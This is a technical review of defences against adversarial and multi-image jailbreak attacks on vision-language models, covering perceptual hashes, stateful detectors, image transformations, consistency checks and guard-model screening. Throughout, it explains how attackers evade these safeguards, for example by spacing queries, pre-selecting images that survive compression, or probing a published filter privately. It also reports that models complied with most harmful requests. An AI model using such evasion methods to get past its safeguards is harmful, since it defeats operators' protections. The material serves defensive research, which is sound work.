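Much of the evidence on perceptual hashes comes from studies of proposals to check images on people's phones against a database of known illegal images. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested five common hashes and evaded detection for more than 99.9% of images without changing what they showed. The changes also varied so much that adding the altered images to the database would not have helped. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) reached a similar conclusion about NeuralHash, Apple's neural-network hash.

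An attacker has an advantage when the hashing software runs on a phone, because they can run unlimited private tests on it. An operator who filters images on a server can keep the fingerprint secret, which helps, but *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) cites research in which attackers evaded hashes on a server with only a limited number of submissions.

*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) claims that adversarial training alone (training a hash on the kind of altered pictures an attacker would make) makes evasion "extremely difficult", even for someone who has the model's parameters, and notes that NeuralHash had no protection against such attacks. Training would have to improve existing neural hashes a great deal, because a fully informed attacker evaded eight of them 98.6% of the time on average, according to Sun, Kim and colleagues in *Double Down on Defense* (2026).

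Their own defence, DualShield, reduced this to 11.8% without retraining the hashes. It reduced evasion from 20.6% to 1.3% against attackers with no access to the hash's parameters. DualShield makes a small change to a picture before publication so that later copies will match it more reliably. To check whether two pictures match, it compares many slightly noisy copies of them and takes the majority verdict.

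A near-duplicate filter can use only the second part, because its reference picture is the attacker's own first upload, which the operator cannot prepare. Such a filter would therefore probably perform worse than the results for the complete defence suggest.

The noisy comparisons also provide a guarantee. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the pictures match in at least a share $p$ of comparisons, then no change to the new picture smaller than

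$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can prevent a match. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$ give $R = 0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$. Sun and colleagues report guarantees of about 0.3. This measures the total length of the change ($p = 2$ in the notation for budgets), not the largest change to any pixel.

The guarantee covers only very small changes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, usually scaled from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes every value by 1/255, the total length of the change is $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255 \approx 1.5$, five times the guaranteed limit. At the budget of 12/255 in *LAMP*, the length can reach about 18. The guarantee is mathematically sound but doesn't cover perturbations of the size that multi-image attacks use, so any evidence of protection against them has to come from the measured results.

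Stateful detectors have done no better against attackers who adapt. Li and colleagues described Blacklight as "highly robust" to various countermeasures. Three years later, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* reported tests of six attacks against four detectors, including Blacklight and the 2019 detector by Chen, Carlini and Wagner. At least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more against each detector. The extra submissions would have cost an attacker $1 to $18 on commercial services.

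The weakness is that a rejection shows the attacker that the last picture was too similar. A filter that drops pictures silently would reveal less, but an honest user wouldn't know why the model ignored the second scan.

A learned encoder doesn't fix this problem, because two of the four affected detectors already used one. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes the problem to comparing each new image with individual earlier ones. Harmless images can match by accident, and an attacker can learn to stay just outside the similarity threshold.

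Lee, Fang and Chang respond by rounding pixel values more coarsely and adding secret randomness to the fingerprint. Against this version, two adapted attacks failed on every picture tested, within a limit of 50,000 submissions. Against ordinary Blacklight, the same attacks had succeeded on 35% and 55% of the larger pictures.

On the small pictures, however, both attacks also failed every time against ordinary Blacklight, whereas the 2023 study had measured success rates of 82% and 98%. The newer test may have used weaker versions of the attacks or less suitable settings. It also used only 20 pictures from each set, so the true success rate could be as high as about 14% even though no attempt succeeded.

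### Moving the threshold

Lowering the similarity threshold at which the filter flags a picture catches more attacks but also flags more harmless pictures. An error curve plots the rate of missed attacks against the rate of harmless pictures flagged, with a point for each threshold.

The following example uses invented numbers and the same million requests as before. Suppose the similarity between an attacker's image and its nearest earlier image averages 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Among harmless requests, 98% contain unrelated pictures, whose similarity averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.12. The other 2% contain genuine near-duplicates that are exactly as similar as the attacker's. With roughly bell-shaped distributions, the curve passes through these points:

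| Flag at a similarity of | Hostile requests caught, of 100 | Harmless requests flagged, of 999,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 11 | 2,200 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 10,400 |
| 0.85 | 89 | 19,600 |
| 0.80 | 99 | 26,000 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 66,800 |

As the similarity threshold falls to 0.85, the columns for attacks caught and false alarms rise almost in proportion. Most of these false alarms are near-duplicates, which the filter flags at the same rate as attacks. A more accurate encoder wouldn't help with them, because they are as similar as the attack images. Below 0.80, the filter flags more and more unrelated images, and hardly any attacks are left to catch.

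An attacker can also lower the similarity of the hostile images by altering their fingerprints. If the average falls from 0.90 to 0.75, a threshold of 0.85 catches fewer than one in 100 of them. To catch 89 in 100 again, the operator has to lower the threshold to 0.70, which raises the number of false alarms from 19,600 to 66,800.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* derives a general limit on the detection rate. If the attacker adds random changes with standard deviation $\beta$ to a picture of $d$ values, then

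$$\alpha_{\text{det}} \le F_d\!\left(\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha_{\text{fp}}}\right)$$

where $\alpha_{\text{det}}$ is the detection rate, $\alpha_{\text{fp}}$ the false positive rate and $M$ the average distance between natural pictures. $K_U$ and $K_L$ are the most and the least that the fingerprint stretches distances. $F_d(r)$ is the probability that a list of $d$ standard normal values has a length of at most $r$. Fewer false positives or larger changes lower the limit. But natural pictures usually differ from each other far more than an attacker's versions do, which keeps the limit close to 100%. The formula therefore shows the direction of the trade-off better than its size.

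The same paper measured the curves for Blacklight and another detector, PIHA, with up to a million pictures. Higher detection always came with more false positives, and larger changes made the trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both detectors did poorly once $\beta$ exceeded 0.01, which is about 2.5 steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Hao and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32 steps, so a filter that uses one of these fingerprints might miss many of their images.

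Results against attackers who adapt were much like the invented example. In the 2023 tests of stateful detectors, loosening Blacklight's match criterion raised its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, which would add 7,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. Every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, because the attacks spaced their pictures further apart.

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye estimate that a phone-scanning system with thresholds loose enough to make evasion harder would probably have to flag more than a billion images a day.

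## Transforming images before the model sees them

A transformation slightly alters every image before the model receives it, so it can act on the first image of an attack, which a near-duplicate filter passes unchanged. It needs no record of earlier uploads and works whether or not the images look alike. It helps only if it disrupts what the attacker added more easily than what the user wants the model to see.

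### Why a perturbation can be fragile

As a simplification, suppose that an attack's effect on the model is a weighted sum of its changes to the $n$ pixel values:

$$\text{effect} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\delta_i$$

If all the weights have the same size $w$ but different signs, an attacker who knows the signs can move each of the $n$ values by $\epsilon$ in the useful direction, for a total effect of $nw\epsilon$. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, and their typical effect would be $\sqrt{n}\,w\epsilon$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the attacker's changes have about 388 times the effect of random ones.

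Real models aren't weighted sums, but the example shows why a barely visible change can have a large effect. That effect depends on each pixel's change having the right sign. If the whole picture shifts by one pixel, many of the signs will be wrong.

Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, cite earlier findings that perturbations usually change fine, pixel-level detail more than the shapes people recognise. They also expect adversarial images to lie in narrow "spikes" near the boundary between two answers, where a small change to the image could restore the right answer. Not every small change would work, though, since adding a little random noise often fails to stop attacks.

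### What each transformation does

Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. If each pixel has been changed by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random, a plain average over a 3-by-3 square leaves a typical change of $\epsilon/3$, and one over a 5-by-5 square leaves $\epsilon/5$. Blurring hardly alters a patch of blue sky, because its pixels are already nearly the same colour, but it makes small print harder to read.

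JPEG compression saves space by discarding detail that people hardly notice, which is where many perturbations are. It splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from an even tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the amount $c$ of each pattern to a multiple of a step size $q$:

$$\hat{c} = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

With a step size of 10, JPEG rounds away a perturbation that adds 4 units of a fine pattern to a blank wall, because 4 rounds to 0. But if the picture already contains 53 units of that pattern, as it might in grass or hair, adding the same 4 units makes 57, and the rounded value goes from 50 to 60. JPEG can therefore preserve or even enlarge a perturbation in detailed parts of a picture. The quality setting controls the step sizes. In the most common software, compared with quality 50, the steps are a fifth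 as large at quality 90, half as large at quality 75, and five times as large at quality 10, up to a cap.

Shrinking a picture blends neighbouring pixels much as blurring does, and enlarging it again can't restore the lost detail. Resizing and cropping also move the adversarial pattern relative to the patches the image encoder divides the picture into, so changes that worked together in one patch may be split between two. Cropping can also remove information the model needs, such as the total at the edge of a photographed receipt.

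Adding noise is different because it doesn't remove any of the perturbation. In the weighted-sum example, noise as large as the perturbation would typically shift the sum by 1/388 as much as the perturbation does, in a random direction, and the perturbation's own effect would remain. Noise can still help if it disrupts a real model's response to the perturbation, but the example gives no reason to expect much from a small amount.

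Purification with a diffusion model adds noise too, but then removes it. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *BlueSuffix*, use one to clean images in two stages. The first stage adds noise in $S$ steps:

$$x_s = \sqrt{\alpha_s}\,x_{s-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_s}\,\eta_s$$

where $x_0$ is the uploaded image, $\eta_s$ is fresh random noise and $\alpha_s$ sets how much of it enters at each step. If $\bar\alpha$ is the product of all the $\alpha_s$, the result contains the original image, perturbation included, multiplied by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$, plus noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}$. The model then removes the noise step by step.

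Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and $\bar\alpha = 0.9$. A perturbation of 12/255 of the range shrinks to 0.09, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. The diffusion model has learned what ordinary pictures look like, so it tends to rebuild edges and surfaces but not a faint pattern that resembles the noise around it. More noise hides larger perturbations but also more of the picture. If the noise obscures a digit on an invoice, the diffusion model may replace it with a plausible wrong one, which is arguably worse for the user than a blurred one.

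BlueSuffix also uses a language model to rewrite the user's text and a small text generator trained to add a suffix that leads the protected model to respond safely. Zhao and colleagues tested the system on three open models and on Gemini 1.5 Flash. They report that it reduced the success of a leading attack by about 70% on open models and about 50% on Gemini. These reductions are for all three parts together. The two text parts could lower attack success even if the image were unchanged, so the totals don't show how much the purifier contributed.

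### Tests of simple transformations

The clearest comparison of simple transformations comes from Li, Ren and Zhu (2026), in *Seeing No Evil*. They applied them to adversarial images from an earlier attack and from their own, then measured jailbreak success on Qwen-VL with a benchmark of 100 harmful requests:

| Transformation | Earlier attack | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 92% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 5% | 6% |
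| JPEG, quality 50 | 6% | 6% |
| Blur, 3 by 3 pixels | 8% | 9% |
| Blur, 5 by 5 pixels | 2% | 3% |
| Shrinking to 90% and enlarging again | 7% | 10% |
| Cropping to 90% | 9% | 7% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 66% | 91% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.02 | 67% | 91% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.05 | 5% | 19% |
| Brightness and contrast up 10% | 6% | 85% |
| Brightness and contrast down 10% | 6% | 16% |

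JPEG, blur, resizing and cropping all stopped most of the attacks. The test used only 100 requests, so most of the differences between these methods could be due to chance. Mild noise, with a standard deviation of 0.02 (about 5 steps out of 255), had no clear effect, as the weighted-sum example would suggest. Noise at 0.05 (about 13 steps) did work, but Li, Ren and Zhu don't report how any of the transformations affected harmless requests, so the model may just have been worse at interpreting such noisy pictures.

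JPEG compression at quality 90 worked as well as at quality 50, which is surprising because few people would notice its effect on a photograph. This suggests that the images were extremely fragile, but images an attacker designed to survive compression might be less so. The brightness results are another reason for caution, because the same 10% increase stopped nearly all of the earlier attack but almost none of the newer one.

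The remaining 6% may not be due to the images either. Some of the 100 requests might get a harmful answer, or one the judge counts as harmful, with no image. If so, JPEG may have removed the images' entire effect.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, tested defences against a different kind of attack. It counts as successful if the model carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's. For example, a user asks whether there is any cutlery in a picture, and the model names an animal. The table gives averages over five open models, calculated from the published rates, for pictures from two standard collections:

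| Defence | MSCOCO (everyday scenes) | ImageNet (single objects) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 90% |
| Random resizing and padding | 16% | 30% |
| Random rotation, up to 15 degrees | 17% | 29% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 9% | 18% |
| Hints from three cropped copies | 29% | 39% |
| Majority vote over five masked copies | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Yang and colleagues describe the protection from resizing and rotation as limited. Each prevented at least 60 successful attacks per 100 attempts, but 16% to 30% of attacks still succeeded, which is high for an operator. JPEG compression did better on both collections.

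The averages hide large differences between models. In the cropping method, the model first answers about three parts of the picture, then uses those answers as hints when it answers about the whole picture. With this defence, the attack's success rate on MSCOCO was 0% on BLIP-2 and 53% on the model that Yang and colleagues had used to prepare the attack. The final answer still comes from the full, uncleaned picture, which may be why the method is unreliable.

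Cleaning an attacked image doesn't necessarily restore the right answer. Xu, Luo and Liu tested attacks meant to cause wrong answers on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, with a perturbation budget of 2/255. On an object-recognition benchmark, accuracy was 62.5% on clean images, 25% under attack, and 51% with JPEG compression after the attack. On a benchmark of questions about photographs, the figures were 86%, 45% and 68%. JPEG compression recovered 69% of the lost accuracy on the first benchmark and 56% on the second. Random changes to the image did slightly better, with accuracies of 55% and 70%.

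Compression itself may have caused some of the accuracy loss that remained after JPEG was applied. To test this, a researcher would also have to measure accuracy on compressed clean images. That control matters for any transformation, and it should include receipts, charts and maps, because losing small print would barely affect scores on a benchmark of large, well-lit objects.

### Voting over altered copies

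A transformation can also produce several versions of one image. The model answers from each version separately, and the operator returns the majority answer. The defence in the last row of the Yang table did this with five copies, each with a different random 20% of its pixels blacked out.

If the attack succeeds on each copy with an independent probability $q$, it wins the vote with probability

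$$V(q) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} q^k (1-q)^{5-k}$$

For $q = 0.2$ this is 5.8%, so the vote removes most of the attacks that survive the masking. For $q = 0.6$ it is 68%, slightly worse than using a single copy, because voting reduces the attack's success rate only when $q$ is below 0.5.

By the same formula, the 0.6% attack success rate observed on MSCOCO in the Yang test corresponds to a rate of about 9% for each copy, if the copies were independent. If the attack tended to succeed or fail on the copies together, the rate for one copy would have been lower still. Blacking out pixels therefore seems to account for most of the reduction, cutting success from 94% to 9% or less, and the vote removed much of what remained. An operator who can't generate five answers per query might get most of the benefit from one masked copy, although that would need a direct test.

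Voting is easiest when there are few possible answers, such as "yes" and "no". With free text, the operator has to decide which answers agree. Five refusals in different words should count as five votes for refusing, but a program that compares exact wording would count them as five different answers.

*PDA* uses the same principle but varies the question. It generates five paraphrases, splits each into three simpler questions about the picture, and takes a vote over the results. Under attack, this raised LLaVA's accuracy to 57% on object recognition and 75% on questions about photographs. Adding JPEG compression raised it to 61% and 77%, and adding random image changes raised it to 67% and 80%. Varying the question and transforming the image therefore seem to correct partly different errors.

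However, *PDA* also raised object recognition accuracy on clean pictures, from 62.5% to 75.8%. Splitting up the question evidently helps with ordinary mistakes, so some of the improvement isn't due to better defence. The full version was also slow, taking 15.5 seconds per picture on the larger 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, compared with 4.5 seconds without a defence.

### Raising an alarm when the copies disagree

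An operator can also compare how the model handles an image and its altered copies, and treat differences as a sign of attack. If a slight blur changes a harmful reply to a refusal, the harmful reply probably depended on fine details that the blur disrupted. Three detectors use this idea, but each compares something different.

JailGuard compares the model's answers. If $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the answers to altered copies of the input and $d$ measures how much two answers differ in meaning, a simple version of its rule raises an alarm when

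$$\max_{j,k}\ d(y_j, y_k) > \tau$$

Zhao and colleagues object that JailGuard depends heavily on the protected model's own safety training. If the model refuses some of the copies, the answers differ and JailGuard detects the attack. But if the model gives the harmful answer every time, because its training is weak or because the attack still works on the altered images, the answers agree and JailGuard misses the attack. JailGuard can also mistake a harmless request for an attack when the answers naturally vary. For example, if someone asks for a name for the cat in a photograph, the model may suggest a different one for every copy.

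CIDER compares the image with the user's text before and after denoising. With $E$ for an encoder that puts images and text into one space, $x$ for the image, $\hat{x}$ for its denoised version and $t$ for the text, the rule is roughly

$$\big|\cos(E(x), E(t)) - \cos(E(\hat{x}), E(t))\big| > \tau$$

CIDER denoises an image and flags it if its similarity to the text changes by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, CIDER flags an image whose similarity changes from 0.31 to 0.24, but not one whose similarity changes from 0.31 to 0.29. If a perturbation pulls the image towards a harmful request, removing it by denoising should reduce the similarity. CIDER needs less computation than JailGuard because the protected model doesn't have to answer several times. But denoising can also change a harmless image's similarity to the text, for example by smudging fine print that the question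 is about.

The threshold determines how many such pictures CIDER flags. Weng and colleagues measured accuracy losses for both CIDER and JailGuard, which suggests that the two detectors flag too many harmless inputs. Jia and colleagues include both in their benchmark as defences that act before the model's final answer, though JailGuard has to run the model several times to classify an input.

MirrorCheck (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) has the protected model describe the uploaded image, then uses an image generator to draw a new picture from the description. One or more image encoders embed both pictures, and MirrorCheck flags the upload if their cosine similarity is below a threshold $\tau$. An unaltered photograph of a dog should lead to a description of a dog and then to another picture of a dog. If a perturbation makes the model describe a bus, the new picture will show a bus, and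 the similarity will be low.

Fares and colleagues set the threshold by trying many values and choosing the one with the largest difference between the share of adversarial images flagged and the share of clean images flagged. Average similarities with ten encoders show why one threshold won't do for every model:

| Protected model | Clean images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.70 | 0.42 to 0.47 |
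| LLaVA | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

Adversarial images on LLaVA scored slightly higher than clean images on MiniGPT-4. Fares and colleagues therefore recommend setting a new threshold for each combination of generator and encoders, and each protected model seems to need its own as well. In this setting, detection was 94% to 99% accurate on BLIP-2, where the gap between clean and adversarial scores is wide, and 82% accurate on LLaVA.

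These accuracies combine missed attacks and false alarms. If 90% accuracy meant MirrorCheck misclassified 10% of clean images, it would flag about 100,000 of every million harmless uploads. The threshold-setting method gives the two error rates equal weight, however rare attacks are. An operator with mostly harmless traffic would need a lower threshold to reduce false alarms, and would miss more attacks as a result.

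To make evasion harder, one version of MirrorCheck picks the generator and encoders at random for every check and adds a little noise to the encoders' parameters. Fares and colleagues report that it remains effective against attackers who know the whole method. But it can only detect attacks that make the description differ from the picture. If a photographed note contains a harmful request, an accurate description would produce a picture of a similar note, and MirrorCheck would have no basis for flagging it.

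### Changes that survive

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, attacked OpenVLA and $\pi_0$-FAST, two models that control robot arms from camera pictures and written instructions. They used a visible, natural-looking patch within the camera's view instead of a faint perturbation over the whole picture. Even after JPEG compression at quality 10, which leaves obvious blocks in a photograph, the attack's success rate was 90% on OpenVLA and 100% on $\pi_0$-FAST. With added noise, or fewer brightness levels per colour, it was 98% to 100%.

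An attack counts as successful here if the robot fails its task, which can also happen without an attack. OpenVLA failed in 23% of runs with no patch and in 39.5% with an ordinary, unaltered patch in view. The rates for $\pi_0$-FAST were 14% and 21%. Heavy compression alone could also make a robot perform worse, so the fairest baseline would be runs with compressed images and no patch.

A second measure suggests that the patch, not the compression, caused most of the failures. Han and colleagues counted how often the robot performed the action the attacker wanted, such as standing still. Most of the transformations left this rate close to its level without a defence, although the heaviest compression reduced it somewhat, mainly on OpenVLA.

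These results don't contradict those on Qwen-VL, because the attacks put their signal in different places. JPEG preserves what people can see in an image, including the patch. Averaging nine neighbouring pixels also barely changes a shape fifty pixels wide.

Written words survive for the same reason. A blur strong enough to make a harmful sentence illegible would do the same to a street sign or a page of homework. When the scene itself conveys the message, there is no adversarial noise to remove. The clock, the staircase and the fox from the museum example would still be recognisable after compression. Stopping these attacks requires judging the content, for instance with a guard model (a classifier that checks requests for harm).

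Some perturbations fall between faint noise and visible objects. These are broad, smooth changes, such as a gradual shift in colour, and blur and JPEG compression affect them less than they affect fine patterns of the same strength. A perturbation budget limits how far each pixel value may move, but not how the changes vary across the image, so the same filter can weaken one 12/255 perturbation much more than another.

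Attacks lose less effectiveness to random shifts, rotations and changes of scale if the attacker has prepared the image to withstand them, as Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. A large drop in success on unprepared images is therefore closer to a best case for the defence than to a forecast. The attack by Yang and colleagues already allowed for some transformations, which may partly explain why it still had a success rate of 16% to 30% after random resizing, compared with 7% to 10% for the attacks on Qwen-VL after resizing, though the models and the definitions of success also differed.

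Attackers may account for compression and resizing even if they have never heard of the defence, because so many websites and apps do both to every upload. An operator may also gain less from the defence than a paper reports. If an app already compresses its users' photographs, attacks on it succeed less often than in a laboratory even without the defence, and a second round of JPEG compression at a similar quality won't lower their success rate much further.

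Adaptive tests can show how much of a reported gain would last. Xu, Luo and Liu ran one on the part of *PDA* that varies the question, using images prepared to work across many wordings. Accuracy fell from 57% to 53–55% on object recognition and from 75% to 70–74% on questions about photographs. This result is encouraging for *PDA*, but it isn't evidence about JPEG or blur, because the attacks were prepared for changes to the words, not the image.

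### Several images

Suppose cleaning works well, and each adversarial image has only a 20% chance of surviving it. If an attacker tries five images in turn and survival is independent, the chance that at least one survives is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 \approx 67\%$$

by the same formula as for any repeated attempt. If each image had a 90% chance without cleaning, the defence has cut single-image success by 78% in relative terms, but any-image success by only a third, from almost 100% to 67%. With twenty images, at least one survives 99% of the time.

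Cleaning works better against an attack that needs more than one altered image to survive. If the attack needs at least two of the five images to survive, it succeeds 26% of the time, and if it needs all five, it succeeds 0.03% of the time. Ishmam and colleagues found that altering two images in a prompt worked much better than altering one, so cleaning might weaken their attack more than a series of separate attempts.

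Independence is a strong assumption. If all five images carry the same pattern, a transformation that destroys it in one will often destroy it in the others. In the extreme case, the pattern survives in all five images or in none, so the chance that it survives in at least one is 20% rather than 67%. This is better for the defender when the attack needs only one image, but worse when it needs all five, because the chance that the pattern survives in all of them rises from 0.03% to 20%.

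The figure is also lower when some requests are harder than others, as with any repeated attempts. If each image has a 40% chance of succeeding on half of the requests and no chance on the rest, at least one of five images succeeds on only 46% of requests.

An attacker can also choose which images to send. JPEG compression at a fixed quality produces the same output every time, so anyone who knows the setting and has a copy of the model can compress a hundred adversarial images and upload only those that still fool the model. The chance that each of these survives the defence is close to 100%, regardless of the average survival rate across all hundred.

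Random transformations make such a selection less reliable, but if the defence draws a new crop or rotation for each upload, an attacker can send the same image five times and get five chances. An operator could prevent this by basing the random choice on a secret key and the image's fingerprint, so that the same image always gets the same transformation. A near-duplicate filter would have a similar effect, subject to the limits of such fingerprints.

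Transforming images can also spoil the answers to harmless requests with several pictures. If a user asks for the differences between two drawings, and the defence crops one at the left and the other at the right, the answer will be wrong. The defence should therefore apply the same transformation to every image in a request. Even then, blur or compression may remove the small difference that the user wanted to find.

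False alarms also become more likely as the number of images grows. If a detector has an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless image, a request with twenty harmless images has a 33% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. The operator could raise the detection threshold for each image, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

Processing extra copies takes a lot of computation when requests are large. For a request with twenty images, a vote over five copies of each means processing a hundred images, and MirrorCheck would have to generate twenty new ones. MirrorCheck could also miss attacks in which altered images change how the model interprets clean ones, because a separate description of each image might still be accurate.

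A defender can transform one image at a time and check whether the answer changes. For the shopping page with four bicycles, the model would have to answer five times, once for the original page and once for each version with one photograph blurred. If blurring the second photograph corrects the model's answer about the fourth bicycle's gears, the second photograph is probably adversarial. But if two photographs are adversarial and either is enough to mislead the model, blurring only one of them would not correct the answer.

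All of this is arithmetic and inference from single images. Yang and colleagues; Li, Ren and Zhu; Xu, Luo and Liu; and Fares and colleagues all tested one image at a time. BlueSuffix pairs one image with one text, and Han and colleagues used one patch in front of one camera. Ishmam and colleagues came closest to a direct test, finding that random noise barely lowered the success of a multi-image attack. But noise was also the weakest transformation on Qwen-VL, so this result is little evidence of how JPEG, blur or diffusion would do against the same attack.

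## Screening images one by one or together

Similarity filters and cleaning do not help if an attacker's images are unaltered and have little in common. The defence then has to depend on the meaning of the request. Operators often use a guard model for this, a classifier that labels each request safe or unsafe under a written policy. Many guard models are language models with extra training for the task.

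Suppose a request has text $t$ and images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the guard $g$ returns 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe". Per-image screening runs the guard on each image separately, with or without the text, and blocks the request if

$$\max_i\, g(x_i, t) = 1$$

Joint screening gives the guard everything at once and blocks the request if

$$g(x_1, \dots, x_n, t) = 1$$

### Why checking the parts isn't enough

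Suppose a school cook planning lunches sends a chatbot photographs of a dish and of a child's allergy card, and asks for a serving plan. The chatbot should write the plan unless the dish contains something the child is allergic to.

| | Card: peanut allergy | Card: milk allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Peanut noodles | Block | Pass |
| Cheese toast | Pass | Block |

Each of the four pictures belongs to two pairs, one showing a safe lunch and the other a dangerous one. A guard that checks pictures one by one can pass all four, which lets both dangerous lunches through. If it flags any picture, it also blocks a safe lunch.

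Adding up degrees of suspicion doesn't help either. Suppose the guard gives each picture a score $s$ and blocks a pair if the sum exceeds a threshold $\tau$. To block both dangerous lunches, it needs

$$s(\text{noodles}) + s(\text{peanut card}) > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad s(\text{toast}) + s(\text{milk card}) > \tau$$

so the four scores must total more than $2\tau$. But to pass both safe lunches, the same four scores must total at most $2\tau$. No set of scores does both, so the guard has to compare the pictures with each other.

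In real attacks, part of a harmful request may look slightly suspicious by itself, so researchers need to measure how much per-image screening catches.

### Requests spread over several frames

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Jail*, measured this on six open models that accept video, using 750 harmful requests and videos of five frames. In one version of their attack, the whole request was legible in a single frame. In the other, it was spread over successive frames. The table gives average attack success rates:

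| Defence | Whole request in one frame | Request spread over frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.00% | 90.96% |
| Protected model checks each frame | 0.04% | 72.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision checks each frame with the text | 91.45% | 90.75% |
| Safety instruction added to the prompt | 44.78% | 45.31% |

The frame check stopped nearly every attack that showed the whole request in one frame, but only about a fifth of the otherwise successful attacks that spread it across frames. The two versions differ only in how they display the request, so spreading it out explains the gap. With the check in place, the spread-out attacks still succeeded 55.87% to 89.47% of the time, depending on the model.

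Llama Guard 3 Vision, a dedicated guard, hardly helped even when the request was clearly visible. The protected models did much better as guards, although they had complied with 94% of these requests when asked to answer them. A model can therefore be good at classifying requests even if it is bad at answering them safely.

The attack could make up to 25 attempts per request and adjust them to the model's answers, so these rates apply to a persistent attacker. They don't measure how many harmless videos the frame check would block. Chen and colleagues also didn't test a guard that received all the frames together.

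### A filter that receives everything at once

Xu and colleagues did test one, against their own *DMN* attack, which spreads a request over about 19 images. Their results are averages over ten models and 500 harmful requests:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 89.32% |
| QwenGuard (a guard model) | 78.46% |
| Self-Reminder (safety instructions) | 72.02% |
| ECSO (replaces suspect images with descriptions) | 66.18% |
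| AdaShield-S (safety instructions) | 65.20% |
| Joint filter | 28.86% |

The joint filter is GPT-5, instructed to treat all the images and the text as one request and to answer only "safe" or "dangerous". It lowered the attack success rate by 60 percentage points, compared with 24 for the best existing defence.

The table also gives a rough idea of how many attacks the filter missed. The 28.86% of attacks that succeeded must have passed it. Another 10.68% would have failed without any defence, and some or all of those may also have passed. The filter therefore missed between 29% and 40% of attacks, assuming the models responded to the ones that passed as they did without the filter.

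When GPT-5 was answering the same requests, it complied with 83.2% of them. Like the open models in the video tests, it was much better at recognising the attack than at resisting it.

It's harder to say how much of the improvement comes from joint screening, because GPT-5 is far more capable than the 7-billion-parameter model QwenGuard is built on. GPT-5 was also the only defence instructed to expect harmful content spread over several images. A researcher could isolate the effect of joint screening by giving GPT-5 the same warning but only one image at a time. Another useful control would be to give it all the images without the warning.

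Xu and colleagues designed the filter with full knowledge of the attack, but their comparison of defences doesn't include an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to get past the filter. The filter is a convenient target for such an attack because the paper prints its instructions and anyone can pay for access to GPT-5. An attacker could test requests in private and send only those that pass. Even without this testing, an attacker could keep trying. With a 28.86% chance of success per attempt, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 82% of the time.

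The filter blocked five (2.5%) of the ordinary requests it was tested on, which were the first 200 tasks in a benchmark of reasoning about several images. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 6%. Xu and colleagues mention that a few of the 200 were somewhat harmful, so some of the five blocks may have been correct.

A bigger problem is that reasoning puzzles look nothing like attacks. The filter is instructed to choose "dangerous" in borderline cases, and a set of puzzles contains few of those. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for guards, includes harmless requests whose wording resembles known jailbreaks. Gemini-2.5-Flash wrongly flagged 37% of these, and did so more often when the request had a visual part. The benchmark also replaces the harmful content of some requests with meaningless filler. One small model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, still flagged 87% of them on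 average, so it must have been reacting to something other than harmful content.

A filter instructed to look for requests split into many pieces could also flag harmless requests because of their format. A simple test would be to send it a pancake recipe split across nineteen photos.

### Guards for combined meaning

Most guards that check for harmful combinations of image and text consider only one image at a time. CrossGuard, by Zhang, Li and Lu (2025), is a 7-billion-parameter model trained to label a pair of one image and one text as safe or unsafe. Across five benchmarks, it let through an average of 2.79% of harmful inputs. The most relevant benchmark has 167 pairs in which the image and text are each harmless but harmful in combination. CrossGuard missed nine of these pairs, or 5.39%.

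On the same pairs, the attack success rate was 48.92% against GPT-4o and 23.95% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these figures are not comparable with CrossGuard's. Zhang and colleagues count every harmful input that CrossGuard labels safe, whereas for the two commercial models they count every answer without a stock refusal phrase, and some of those answers may have been harmless. To measure CrossGuard's effect on ordinary users, they tested it on general questions about pictures, which are easy to tell apart from attacks.

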